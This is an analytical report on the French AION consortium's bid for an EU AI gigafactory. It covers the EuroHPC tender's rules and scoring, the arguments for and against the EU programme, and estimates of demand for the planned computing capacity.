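The size and experience requirements are modest for projects of this kind. Together, the companies behind a bid need average annual revenue above €200 million, and EDF's revenue alone is more than 500 times that. Within the last three years, they must also have built a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, operated one of that size, and earned at least €5 million from selling AI computing services to a range of customers.

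A group cannot normally change its members between the deadline and the signing of the contract, and EuroHPC will reject its bid if it does. The exceptions are mainly for mergers and for members that become ineligible. To be a full member of AION's bidding group, Mistral would therefore have to join before the deadline, though it could still become a customer later.

### How EuroHPC will choose

EuroHPC evaluates the bids in two parts. Part 1 covers technical quality (40 percent), potential impact (20 percent) and financial feasibility (40 percent). A bid needs at least 60 points out of 100 on each, and must also reach a minimum on every sub-criterion. For example, the investors' commitment is worth 25 points, and a bid that gets fewer than 15 of them is rejected.

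In part 2, the result of part 1 counts for half of the final score. Scale and service together count for a quarter, and price for the remaining quarter. Combining the two parts gives these weights:

| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Price of computing time | 25% |
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of accelerators | 12.5% |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5% |
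| Potential impact | 10% |

Within potential impact, 60 of the 100 points are for "EU added value", which includes technological sovereignty. This criterion makes up 6 percent of the final score, although a low mark on it can eliminate a bid.

For the price score, EuroHPC divides each chip's hourly price by the chip's performance index. A Vera Rubin chip at €14.52 an hour counts as €2, the same as an H100 at €2. The cheapest bid gets 100 points, and a bid that costs 25 percent more gets 80. Because the public budget is fixed, a lower price means the consortium must supply more hours for the same income from the contract.

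In Lot 1, a bid's score for scale stops rising at 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase one and 100,000 in phase two. A bid of that size would score 10 points more, out of 100, in the final ranking than one that only met the minimums. AION's first 100 megawatts would probably earn full marks, so promising a gigawatt would add no more points on this criterion.

Independent technical and financial experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board makes the final choice. EuroHPC had said that member states would have no role in the selection, partly so that the support would not count as a decision by the state under state aid rules. But the participating countries have seats on the board, so they are not fully separate from the selection.

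EuroHPC cannot select a project, however high its score, unless its host country has firmly committed funding for phase one. If that funding is enough for only one project, a lower-ranked bid from the same country loses even if it outscores bids from other countries. France has promised its €100 million to a single project, so AION would have to finish ahead of any other French bid in Lot 1, unless France finds more money. Good bids that are not selected go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the board can extend by up to another 12.

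### What the contract fixes

The winner signs a framework contract, which sets the general terms for 6.5 years, together with a first specific contract for phase one. If the winner signed in mid-2027, the site would have to open by the end of 2028, and phase-one payments would stop by the end of 2033. Further specific contracts would cover phase two.

EuroHPC will not hold a new competition for phase two. It will adjust the original price per unit of performance with a formula:

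new price = 0.8 × original price × inflation ratio × computing price ratio + 0.2 × original price

The inflation ratio combines producer prices for electronics and energy. The computing price ratio tracks cloud companies' prices for three kinds of accelerator, adjusted for performance. If producer prices rose by 10 percent and computing prices halved, the new price would be 64 percent of the original (0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.64). Only a fifth of the original price is fixed, so the consortium bears most of the risk that computing becomes cheaper.

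A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the national authorities buying computing time, oversees each site. The consortium needs the body's approval for major changes to the project's finances, ownership or purpose. This would matter for AION if a main investor wanted to sell its stake after the award.

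## The case for the project, as its backers make it

AION's founders, the European Commission and the French government argue that Europe needs large AI data centres of its own, that public bodies must place early orders to get them built, and that France is a good place for one. Their argument, made piecemeal in press conferences, policy papers and interviews, has five linked premises. Some are checkable facts, while others are forecasts or political judgements.

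| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic strength will depend on access to computing power | Forecast | Weak demand, or computing that stays cheap and plentiful |
| Most AI computing power is in the United States | Fact | Better estimates |
| Europe should not accept the risk of depending on it | Political judgement | A cheaper way to secure access |
| Investors will not build a European alternative at this scale without early orders | Forecast | Similar projects that go ahead without such orders |
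| France has the electricity and the skills | Fact today, forecast for the 2030s | Slow or expensive grid connections |

### Computing power and competitiveness

In their joint statement of 20 May, the founders predicted that the competitiveness of EU economies would "directly depend" on access to computing power that is available, affordable and sovereign. The European Commission also sees AI as a source of productivity growth and Europe's shortage of large computing sites as a bottleneck.

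Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to LeMagIT, Etienne Grass of Capgemini cited a US Federal Reserve study at the May press conference, saying that American companies with more than 250 staff already spend $3,200 a year on tokens per employee, or 2 percent of their wage bill, and that this could rise to 10 or 15 percent. At that level, cheap computing would matter to a company much as cheap energy does to a factory. But if $3,200 is 2 percent of wages, average pay is $160,000, far above the usual American salary, so at least one of those two figures probably does not describe a typical employee.

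Vincent Luciani of Artefact said that his company's token use per person had grown tenfold in three months, and that many clients had seen similar growth. Artefact advises companies on AI, so it is likely to be a heavier user than most.

Scaleway's *Our VivaTech 2026 Takeaways* (2026), the fullest written version of the case, puts the EU's private data centre capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. It forecasts a shortfall of 19 gigawatts by 2036 and reports that asking prices for small leases in European data centres have risen by 51 percent since 2022. The price rise is better evidence of a shortage than a ten-year forecast, but all these figures cover data centres in general, and only about 12 percent of the EU's capacity was ready for AI in 2025.

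Even if computing power becomes as important as the backers expect, a French company could rent it from an American provider. The case for AION therefore also depends on where the computing power is and who controls it.

### The American share and the European share

Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, said at the press conference that 80 percent of the world's computing power was in the United States, according to Maddyness. LeMagIT, reporting the same event, gave his figure as 90 percent.

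The best independent estimate is lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, used customs records to work out where AI chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is rising, from 60 to 63 percent in 2022–2024 to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as given in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. Lucas's 80 percent is somewhat high for the total but about right for the newest chips. The 90 percent figure matches the combined share of the United States and China in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

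Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives a similar estimate for the EU alone. Europe produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

| Estimate | What it measures | US | China | Europe |
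|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas, May 2026 | Computing power, not further defined | 80% or 90% | Not given | Not given |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of GPU clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | Not given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power of AI chips supplied since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Not given |
| MUFG, February 2026 | Computing power for advanced AI | 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU) |
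| Europe 2031, 2026 | Electrical capacity of AI data centres | Not given | About 11% | About 5% |

Scaleway's figures are consistent with Europe having about 5 percent of the world's AI capacity. If 12 percent of the EU's 12.4 gigawatts was ready for AI, that was about 1.5 gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and 1.5 gigawatts is 5 percent of that, although Europe 2031 counts Norway and the United Kingdom as part of Europe. Scaleway also states that the EU has about 20 percent of the world's data centre capacity, but that figure includes ordinary data centres.

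The backers' case is mainly about control of AI computing power, which is different from where the computers are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who benefits from it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some American-owned computers are in Europe, so the share under European control is probably below 5 percent, which strengthens the backers' case.

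Lucas called AION an opportunity to "reverse the trend", but one project could not do that. Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, and AION's full gigawatt would be 0.3 percent of that. Europe would need about 56 gigawatts to reach 15 percent, but Europe 2031 expects it to have 21 on current plans. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That is nearly 60 times AION's estimated cost. AION could still give its customers a European supplier.

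### The risk of dependence

Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, said in the joint statement that Europe could not let itself depend on "infrastructure designed, financed and operated elsewhere". The backers gained an example of the risks of such dependence about three weeks later, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred the American company Anthropic from supplying its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users, as Fortune (2026) reported.

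Nolan (2026) wrote in *shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI* that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" for the first time. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU had to negotiate with the White House over access and that its own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the users cut off. Jones (2026) reported in *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* that the Commission called the incident another example of why Europe needs technological autonomy. Lucas also cited the incident.

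The order showed that the US government is able and willing to withdraw an AI service from Europe. It is a weaker argument for building AION, because the government restricted models, not computing power. A European company with its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable 5. AION would have helped only if the company had another model good enough to use instead, such as one from Mistral.

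In The French Tech Journal's *Scaleway CEO Damien Lucas* (2026), Lucas said that when Nvidia's H100s were scarce in 2023, the American hyperscalers put American customers ahead of European ones. A European operator could set different priorities, although Lucas acknowledged that Scaleway buys all its processors from the United States.

Owning more of the technology is one of several ways to reduce this risk, and how much Europe should pay to do so is a political question. The research organisation RAND advised the Commission to aim for "strategic indispensability" instead of independence in every part of the technology. Under this approach, Europe would build infrastructure important enough to AI that it could negotiate continued access to foreign computing power and models. French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed a "third way", in which countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the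 Gulf states would pool computing power and investment to depend less on the United States and China. GZERO Media, which reported the proposal, also cited an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years.

### The lesson of the cloud market

"We must not repeat the mistakes of the cloud," Reynaud said in May, according to Maddyness. LeMagIT attributed almost the same words to Lucas.

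European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act. Three foreign hyperscalers now hold more than 70 percent. Lucas told The French Tech Journal that the three American companies held about 85 percent of a market worth €80 billion, but 85 percent is more likely the share of all non-European providers. The Commission wants European companies to reach 30 percent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

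A large cloud company can spread the cost of its data centres and software over many customers, which lets it add services that smaller rivals cannot afford. Customers then build their own systems around those services, which makes switching expensive. Reynaud argues that AI customers are not yet tied to providers in this way, so Europe still has time if it builds quickly. Lucas estimated that Europe started ten years late in cloud computing but is only about a year behind in AI. The one-year figure is his own judgement, and the rising American share of new chips suggests that the gap in computing power is widening.

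The comparison also depends on why European cloud companies lost customers to American ones. OVHcloud and Scaleway already had data centres. A gigafactory would address the problem if customers left because these companies were too small, but more chips would not be enough if they left because the American companies offered better software and a wider choice of services.

Scaleway says AION's 28 companies cover everything from electricity to finished applications. It hopes they can coordinate as well as a hyperscaler without putting one company in control. They would have to negotiate decisions that Amazon or Microsoft can make internally.

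### Early orders and the SpaceX comparison

A company that wants to build a large AI data centre has to spend most of the money before it has customers. Lucas said that a data centre room with a thousand servers used to draw 100 kilowatts, and a single rack of AI equipment can now draw as much. Sites that once cost millions now cost billions. Builders and their lenders therefore look for "off-take", binding commitments to use the capacity later. The French think tank Groupe d’études géopolitiques (2025) argued that neither private companies nor governments could bear the equipment costs alone.

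Private investors are nevertheless planning very large data centres in France without the EU's tender. Campus IA at Fouju is one, although the public bank Bpifrance is among its backers. Ardian expects its campus near Paris to appeal to American hyperscalers. The premise is more convincing if narrowed to the claim that, without early European orders, investors will build mainly for American customers or with foreign capital. Scaleway says that companies in AION's network have expressed interest in using the site, which is not a commitment to buy capacity.

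Reynaud wants governments to fill the gap as customers. "We don't want subsidies," he said. "We want public procurement." He compared the idea to NASA's relationship with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. NASA's launch orders helped SpaceX grow, and it now sells launches to many other customers. In the same way, public orders would help AION raise money and then attract private customers.

For the comparison to hold, several things would have to be true:

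- **The public buyers need the service.** If they buy computing time that they do not use, or pay more than the market price, the purchase is partly a subsidy.
- **The orders are large enough to change investors' decisions.** Phase one of the tender would bring in about 2 percent of AION's estimated cost, and both phases together no more than a tenth.
- **The supplier gets better at something that it can sell to others.** SpaceX designs and builds its own rockets, so experience improved its product. AION would buy most of its chips, and much of the gain from better chips would go to their designers.
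- **Other customers follow.** Public orders would use only a small part of AION's capacity, so most of its income would have to come from businesses.

The tender resembles the SpaceX model in that public bodies would pay for services after receiving them. The comparison is much weaker on the size of the orders and on who owns the technology.

Even for SpaceX, politicians and executives disagree about which public money counts as a purchase and which as a subsidy. Space Daily's *Macron calls Musk an oversubsidised guy prompting retort* reported that Macron had called Musk "oversubsidised". Musk replied that all the government funding for Tesla and SpaceX came to only about 1 percent of their combined value. That figure does not show how much public money mattered when the companies were small, the period Reynaud's comparison concerns.

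### A market for European chips

The Commission also expects the gigafactories to help European chip designers, arguing that large and predictable demand for computing will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and, "in due course", to manufacture them there. Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, made the same case for two French start-ups among AION's partners. He told the press conference that new chip companies everywhere begin with public orders, and that without such a chance Europe will never have its own Nvidia.

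This forecast assumes that the operators will choose European chips, but they could just as well meet the demand for computing time with Nvidia's products. The tender gives bidders only a modest reason to prefer a European design, because the scoring gives far more weight to price than to technological sovereignty. Reynaud has also promised customers the best GPUs available. However, AION's founders have shown some willingness to buy European, as Scaleway has already ordered inference chips from VSORA.

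### Why France

The arguments about competitiveness, dependence and early orders would support a gigafactory in Germany or Finland equally well, so AION's founders also make a case for France, based mainly on its electricity and AI industry. Reynaud said that the EU would not build 27 gigafactories for 27 countries, and that it would be a "massive failure" if France did not get one.

According to Scaleway, France exported 92.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and low-carbon sources supplied 95.2 percent of mainland generation. The country also has AI laboratories, model developers and engineering schools, so the operator could find staff and customers nearby. Scaleway cites the think tank Interface, which warns that AI factories in regions without local expertise "face an uphill battle".

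These are real advantages, but a national surplus of electricity does not guarantee a grid connection at a particular site. Groupe d'études géopolitiques, which also favours more computing capacity in France, argued that nuclear power would help AI only if data centres got priority access to it and the cost of connecting them stayed under control.

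## The case against the EU plan, as critics made it in 2026

In early May 2026, about two weeks before AION's founders presented their project, Politico reported doubts in Brussels about whether Europe needed the EU's gigafactories. The doubts came from two members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Sergey Lagodinsky of the German Greens and Eva Maydell of Bulgaria, and from Nicoleta Kyosovska, a researcher at the think tank CEPS. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, defended the plan. Other news outlets retold the story, and Techzine wrote of "widespread criticism".

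Some critics said that nobody had shown who would pay for the computing time. Others wanted the money to go to industrial uses of AI, thought the plan too small and too national, or complained that the process was too slow and changeable for companies to rely on. Meeting one of these objections can make another worse. For example, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, would welcome a bigger programme, but it would worry anyone who expects the machines to stand idle.

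### No business case

Lagodinsky told an event in Brussels that nobody had been able to explain the gigafactories' business model to him, according to El HuffPost's *Un eurodiputado, sobre el plan europeo de 20.000 millones para gigafactorías*. He complained that some decision-makers wanted more computing capacity but could not say what they would use it for, Világgazdaság's *Tapintható a feszültség, nem ússzák meg válaszok nélkül* (2026) reported. A convincing list of customers would answer this complaint, because he was objecting to missing evidence and did not claim to know that demand was too low.

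Kyosovska doubted that the customers existed. Few European companies develop models that need so many chips, and Mistral, the best known of them, was already building its own data centres. She had warned in a CEPS report that the gigafactories could become "cathedrals in the desert". The essay *The AI Gigafactory* reports that experts at a roundtable in Amsterdam on 10 March 2026 agreed there was no clear business case.

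The heads of two of Germany's largest technology companies made similar arguments, at least one of them in 2025. Christian Klein of the software company SAP said in a Bloomberg interview on 13 July 2025 that "there is not the same demand for these chips in Europe" as in the United States, where many companies train large language models. The trade news site PPC Land called this a challenge to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had urged Europe to build more. Klein also said he did not think Europe needed five new AI data centres, according to Industriemagazin's *SAP-Chef Christian Klein*. Roland Busch of Siemens objected to building infrastructure before anyone had defined a use for it, according to osna.fm's *Businesses Doubt Billions Will Boost Competitiveness*.

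SAP and Siemens had considered building a gigafactory themselves. They discussed a joint German proposal with Deutsche Telekom, Ionos and the Schwarz Group, but the five could not agree on one by the EU's deadline of 20 June 2025, as heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now* reported. Klein gave his interview about three weeks later. He and Busch therefore knew the plan well, though the failed talks may also have turned them against it. Their views matter mainly because large European companies like SAP and Siemens are the customers a gigafactory's operators would hope to serve. However, Klein's remark is a weak guide to demand in late 2026, because he was talking about chips for training, and companies' everyday use of AI has grown quickly since.

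Smaller technology companies also worried about building first and finding customers later. Frank Karlitschek of the software company Nextcloud raised this concern, and Kai Wawrzinek of the cloud provider Impossible Cloud said such spending "only works if you can ensure usage".

Bastian Koller, who runs the supercomputing centre at the University of Stuttgart, had a more sympathetic explanation for the lack of firm bookings. He told Reuters, in a report cash.ch published as *Europas KI-Gigafactories*, that companies and public bodies struggle to estimate how much computing they will need because the technology is changing so fast. If Koller is right, the lack of orders is only weak evidence that demand will be low. The investor still bears the risk, because a bank cannot lend against a need that customers cannot estimate.

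Given this uncertainty, Andreas Weiss of the German internet industry association Eco would start with smaller data centres and expand them as demand grows. He agreed that Europe urgently needs computing power for AI but called the plan "gigantomania". The Dutch government also preferred to start smaller. It told its parliament in late March that it had chosen infrastructure that could grow with the market, and gave up the idea of a gigafactory.

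### Industrial uses instead of large models

Maydell objected to how the computers would be used, according to the Bulgarian publication Banker. She argued that Europe should concentrate on industrial applications, where it has competitive strengths, instead of chasing the large language models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. She said the EU could not match the investments already made in the United States and that AI was about more than generating text.

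Klein made the economic argument for this in 2025. He expected large language models to become a commodity, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a strong model anyone could download. If good models are cheap and easy to get, most of the profit goes to companies that use them well, such as in car manufacturing or chemicals. Klein said Europe had enough chips and data centres but was short of people who could use models well.

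The weak point is the assumption that Europe will always be able to get good models from elsewhere. In June 2026, a month after Maydell's remarks, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Downloadable models like DeepSeek's are safer because a government cannot withdraw a copy that a company already has, but the developer can still decide not to publish the next version.

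Industrial uses still require computing power, since a manufacturer needs accelerators to adapt a model to its own data and run it every day. Maydell's argument is therefore stronger against a site built mainly to train very large models, which is how the Commission described the gigafactories in February 2025, than against one that mostly runs models for businesses.

In a joint interview with Klein, Busch put reform of the EU's data rules ahead of data centres because companies found it hard to use the industrial data they already had, according to Industriemagazin's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. He complained about regulation again in spring 2026, according to Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments*. Simpler rules might lead Siemens to invest more in Europe whether or not the EU builds any gigafactories, so this is hardly an argument against the programme.

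### Too small and too national

Mensch said that planning the programme at a national level was "completely stupid" and that a successful project had to be "European-wide and much larger", according to The Next Web. In February 2026, when he announced Mistral's Swedish data centre, he had called it "a bit of a trap" to think of AI as something states own, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026).

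His testimony to a French parliamentary inquiry suggests what he means by "larger". According to the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam, Mensch estimated that AI could need about one kilowatt of power per person within five years, or an extra 40 gigawatts in France and nearly 400 in Europe. The EU's seven gigafactories would together have 930 megawatts if each met only the tender's minimum size, less than a quarter of one percent of Mensch's figure for Europe.

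Mensch's numbers are rough and probably too high. One kilowatt for each person in France would be nearly 70 gigawatts, not 40. His 400 gigawatts for Europe is more than the 370 gigawatts projected for the whole world in the Europe 2031 scenario. He put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion over five years, more than four times what AION's founders expect to spend on the same capacity. His company, Mistral, sells AI services and builds data centres, so it would gain from a larger European effort.

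Others with less at stake also think that Europe is building too little. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), Philip Fox and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German AI research organisation, and the economist Monika Schnitzer found that a possible German gigafactory would be at least 50 times smaller than the world's largest announced clusters. They also found that all the data centres then announced for Germany would fall far short of the expected need.

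In September 2026 Schnitzer joined the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager in calling for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Europe 2031 puts 15 percent at about 56 gigawatts in 2031, so even this more modest goal is about 60 times the combined minimum size of the seven sites.

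Jeff Campbell, an executive at the American company Cisco, suggested doubling the investment. Cisco sells network equipment for data centres, so it too has a financial interest in how much is invested.

### Too slow and too changeable

By June 2026 the Commission had repeatedly postponed the call for gigafactory bids and its criteria. Kyriasoglou and colleagues reported that uncertainty about demand and about when the subsidies would arrive was driving away potential partners. *Bloomberg*, a note on that report from the think tank interface, contrasted the political enthusiasm for the programme with the Commission's lack of transparency and administrative progress.

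The amount of public money was as unclear as the date. Achim Weiß, chief executive of Ionos, said the project was "dead" if there was only €4 billion for five sites, according to osna.fm's *German IT Leaders Cast Doubt on AI Gigafactory Plans Amid Funding Gap*. Tim Höttges of Deutsche Telekom said his company would not build on those terms, although he thought Germany and Europe needed a gigafactory.

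Even a company that is sure Europe needs more computing may refuse to reserve land, electricity and capital for a tender whose terms may change. Delay also matters to critics who think the plan is too small. Mensch told French MPs that the next two years would be decisive, because American companies could secure the available electricity before Europeans had organised themselves.

### How the plan can be both too big and too small

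Klein thought five gigafactories were more than Europe needed, while Mensch thought they were far too few. They disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

| Critic | Computing in question | What the critic wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Klein, SAP | Training large language models, as of 2025 | Skilled people and industrial applications |
| Maydell, MEP | Large language models to rival American ones | Industrial applications |
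| Weiss, Eco | Sites with 100,000 chips or more | Smaller sites that grow with demand |
| Mensch, Mistral | AI use by the whole population within five years | A much larger, Europe-wide programme |

Few companies train large models, but almost any company can use one, so Europe could have too few customers for training today and too little capacity for inference in 2031. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*, a study of possible demand for the gigafactories, makes a related distinction between a few anchor customers with heavy computing needs and many customers with low or moderate needs. The first group needs a site with a very large block of connected chips. The second group can share several smaller sites, but the operator has to find and serve far more customers.

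Klein believes that Europe can prosper by using models that others have developed, but Mensch told the inquiry that importing most AI services would create a huge trade deficit and make Europe a "vassal state". Weiss would wait to add chips until customers ask for them, but Mensch fears that by then there would be no electricity left to run them.

If Weiss is wrong, Europe has to rent computing power from American companies for longer. Investors and taxpayers lose money if Mensch is wrong, because the chips they paid for lose most of their value within a few years. The buildings and grid connections last longer, so the cheapest way to prepare for high demand may be to secure land and power early and buy the chips in stages.

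### The Commission's reply

Regnier responded to the doubts about demand by turning to sovereignty. "This is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute," he said, according to Techzine. He argued that European industry wanted places where European law fully protects its data and no other country can interfere.

This partly answers Lagodinsky, because it identifies a group of customers, companies with sensitive data, and explains why they might choose a gigafactory over an American cloud. But Regnier did not say how many such companies there are or what they would pay. The price matters because European cloud services can cost up to 40 percent more than American ones, according to Capgemini's chief operating officer, quoted in Digital Today. Capgemini is one of AION's founders.

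The reply also partly answers Maydell's point, since a manufacturer that wants to keep its designs secret is an industrial user. It does not address Mensch's complaint about size or the companies' complaints about delay. Regnier declined to respond directly to a warning from 18 MEPs about dependence on Nvidia.

In 2025 Regnier had answered the question of demand differently, calling the 76 expressions of interest "a powerful signal", Science|Business reported. But those companies were offering to build gigafactories, and their offers are not evidence that anyone will buy the computing time. Kyosovska suggested that the companies might just be "following the hype".

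### What the July tender changed

The tender of 30 July 2026 responded to several of these complaints. It promises public orders and calls for evidence that bidders have found other customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. The companies therefore have to answer Lagodinsky's question, which they are better placed to do than the Commission. Letters of intent are usually not binding, though, so a bid could look well supported and still have few paying customers.

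The rules also allow American hyperscalers to act as anchor customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) infers that European demand alone may not be enough at first. Services a hyperscaler sells from a gigafactory may be exempt from some sovereignty conditions, although bidders must plan to broaden their customer base over time. The tender therefore improves the business case partly by weakening the argument Regnier had used to defend it.

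Maydell could find more to like in the final design. The sites are to offer inference and fine-tuning as well as training, and their users are to include industry, small companies and public authorities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

Some companies still think the mix of training and use is wrong. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report from late November, cites industry experts who object to an equal split when actual demand is about 30 to 70. They may mean the equal split of public hours in Lot 1, which does not apply when the operator sells the rest of its capacity.

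The planned sites changed little in size because the Commission divided the larger investment target among more of them. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* noted that American technology companies were spending about 20 times as much. Building in two phases partly follows Weiss's idea of starting small. But bidders must commit from the start to building the larger second phase if the public money arrives, whether or not customers have appeared by then.

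The programme also remains largely national, since no site can win without money from its host country.

The call removed much of the uncertainty about the process by giving companies a fixed set of rules. It did not settle the funding for phase two, and EuroHPC has since postponed both deadlines. According to Fakti.bg, three participants in the application process said in November that the industry's early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model. They worried mainly that very few companies would rent computing power to train their own models. Klein had made the same point 16 months earlier.

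### What the criticism means for AION

None of these critics singled out AION. Lagodinsky and Maydell spoke before the eight founders presented their plan, and The Next Web cited the French project as proof that private companies were willing to invest. At a full gigawatt, AION would be about eight times the minimum size for its lot, so it is less open than most bids to the criticism that they are too small, but more open to the criticism that they would be built ahead of demand. With eight French founders and all its sites in France, it also fits Mensch's description of a national project, though Mensch was discussing whether Mistral should join it.

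## Is there enough demand for the computing power?

AION's founders would have to find private customers for almost all of their planned capacity. The first 100 megawatts, an estimated 144,000 H100-equivalents, would supply 1.26 billion hours of H100 computing a year if run nonstop. At an illustrative price of €3 an hour, the public orders in phase one would use about 1 percent of those hours. EuroHPC's tender describes the gigafactory model as "market-driven", as Open Future noted, so the operator bears the loss if the remaining capacity stays idle.

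The European Commission argues that Europe has a "critical deficit" in the large-scale computing it needs to compete with the United States and China. But an operator needs customers who will pay enough to cover its costs, and a country can badly need computing power without having enough such customers.

### What it would take to fill 100 megawatts

The Bertelsmann Stiftung study quotes an estimate that 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in four days. OpenAI reportedly used 100,000 chips to train GPT-5, but it has not disclosed for how long. The last row of the table assumes three months, about as long as GPT-4 took on older chips.

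| Use | H100-hours | Share of first-phase capacity for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model on 16 chips for three days | 1,152 | 0.0001% |
| Repeating the training of GPT-4 | 9.6 million | 0.8% |
| Public orders in phase one, yearly average | 13 million | 1% |
| Three months of training on 100,000 chips | 216 million | 17% |

Very few companies train models at the scale shown in the last row. By October 2025, developers had released 36 models that each took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Mistral had trained two of them, and no other European company had trained any.

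Mistral would also struggle to pay for such a run. At €3 an hour, 216 million hours would cost about €650 million. The company expects revenue of at least €1 billion in 2026, according to *Європа більше не хоче залежати від США та Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency УНН's summary of a Bloomberg report. Even at half the price, one run would cost about a third of that revenue.

Small customers could not easily fill the site with occasional projects either. It would take about 1.1 million of the fine-tuning jobs in the table to use up one year's capacity. AION therefore needs customers that run models continuously, such as software companies that build AI into their products. Most of these customers would sell AI to other businesses, so a manufacturer could use AION's chips without signing a contract with AION.

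### The CEPS study

The warning about "cathedrals in the desert" comes from *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, a CEPS study by Kyosovska and Renda (2025). They examined the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025 to see whether the EU was putting its AI computers in the right places.

The study counted AI research papers, AI patents and venture capital investment in AI start-ups for each European region. It scaled each measure from 0 to 100, added the three together, and compared the highest-scoring regions with the locations of the factories. A separate index ranked countries by electricity price, share of renewable power and carbon emissions.

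Of the 13 factories, only the French one south of Paris and the German ones at Stuttgart and Jülich were in one of the 20 leading regions. Nine were going to sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer. Only Sweden and, to some extent, Finland had electricity prices broadly comparable with those in American and Chinese AI centres.

These findings are about location and provide little evidence of how much computing anyone would buy. Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that researchers can use the machines remotely. Location is also hardly a problem for AION, because most of its likely sites are in Île-de-France, which was among the highest-scoring regions in Europe.

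The study's most relevant evidence on demand is the share of European businesses that use AI, which was 13.5 percent in 2024, compared with an EU target of 75 percent by 2030. The share was about 41 percent among large companies and between 11 and 21 percent among small and medium-sized ones. Kyosovska and Renda conclude that more computing power will not automatically make Europe more competitive.

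The figures are two years old, and AI use has grown since. They also measure how many companies use AI rather than how much computing they need. A bank that uses a model to check every payment could need more chips than thousands of firms whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question. Low adoption is therefore a reason to doubt that customers will come from every part of the economy, but a fairly small number of heavy users could still fill AION's first phase.

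### Why the AI factories are a poor test

The EU's existing AI factories don't offer a direct test of demand for the gigafactories because they work on different terms. According to Kyosovska and Renda, EuroHPC sets aside only about 10 percent of the factories' total computing power for paying commercial users. Researchers and companies can also apply for free time, and experts review their projects. The plan for the gigafactories was to devote more than 65 percent of capacity to commercial use.

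High usage at an AI factory would show that people want computing power when it is free, but not how many of them would pay for it. Low usage would be more worrying for AION, though it could have causes other than weak demand. A company with an urgent project may not want to wait for a review, and software written for Nvidia's chips can be hard to move to the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, which uses AMD chips.

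The factories also have a short record. In late 2025 most of the 13 were still installing machines or building up their services, and Austria's new computer was not due to start until January 2027. The French factory's main machine, Alice Recoque, was due around 2026.

### Companies that want customers first

In the second half of 2025, Science|Business, a news service on research policy, asked people in the technology industry about the gigafactories. Agata Hidalgo of France Digitale, a French start-up association, said that nobody had really asked whether Europe needed them. Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI Association, said he knew of no European company that could afford to train a large language model on its own. He would have preferred to start with two sites and give each a larger share of public money.

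Bienert's association, KI Bundesverband, had welcomed the programme in its May 2025 position paper, *KI Gigafactories*, but warned that operators might not find enough paying customers.

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, said most companies he heard from saw no business case. He said they were joining consortia largely for "political reasons", to satisfy national politicians. If he is right, a long list of bidders would be weak evidence of demand.

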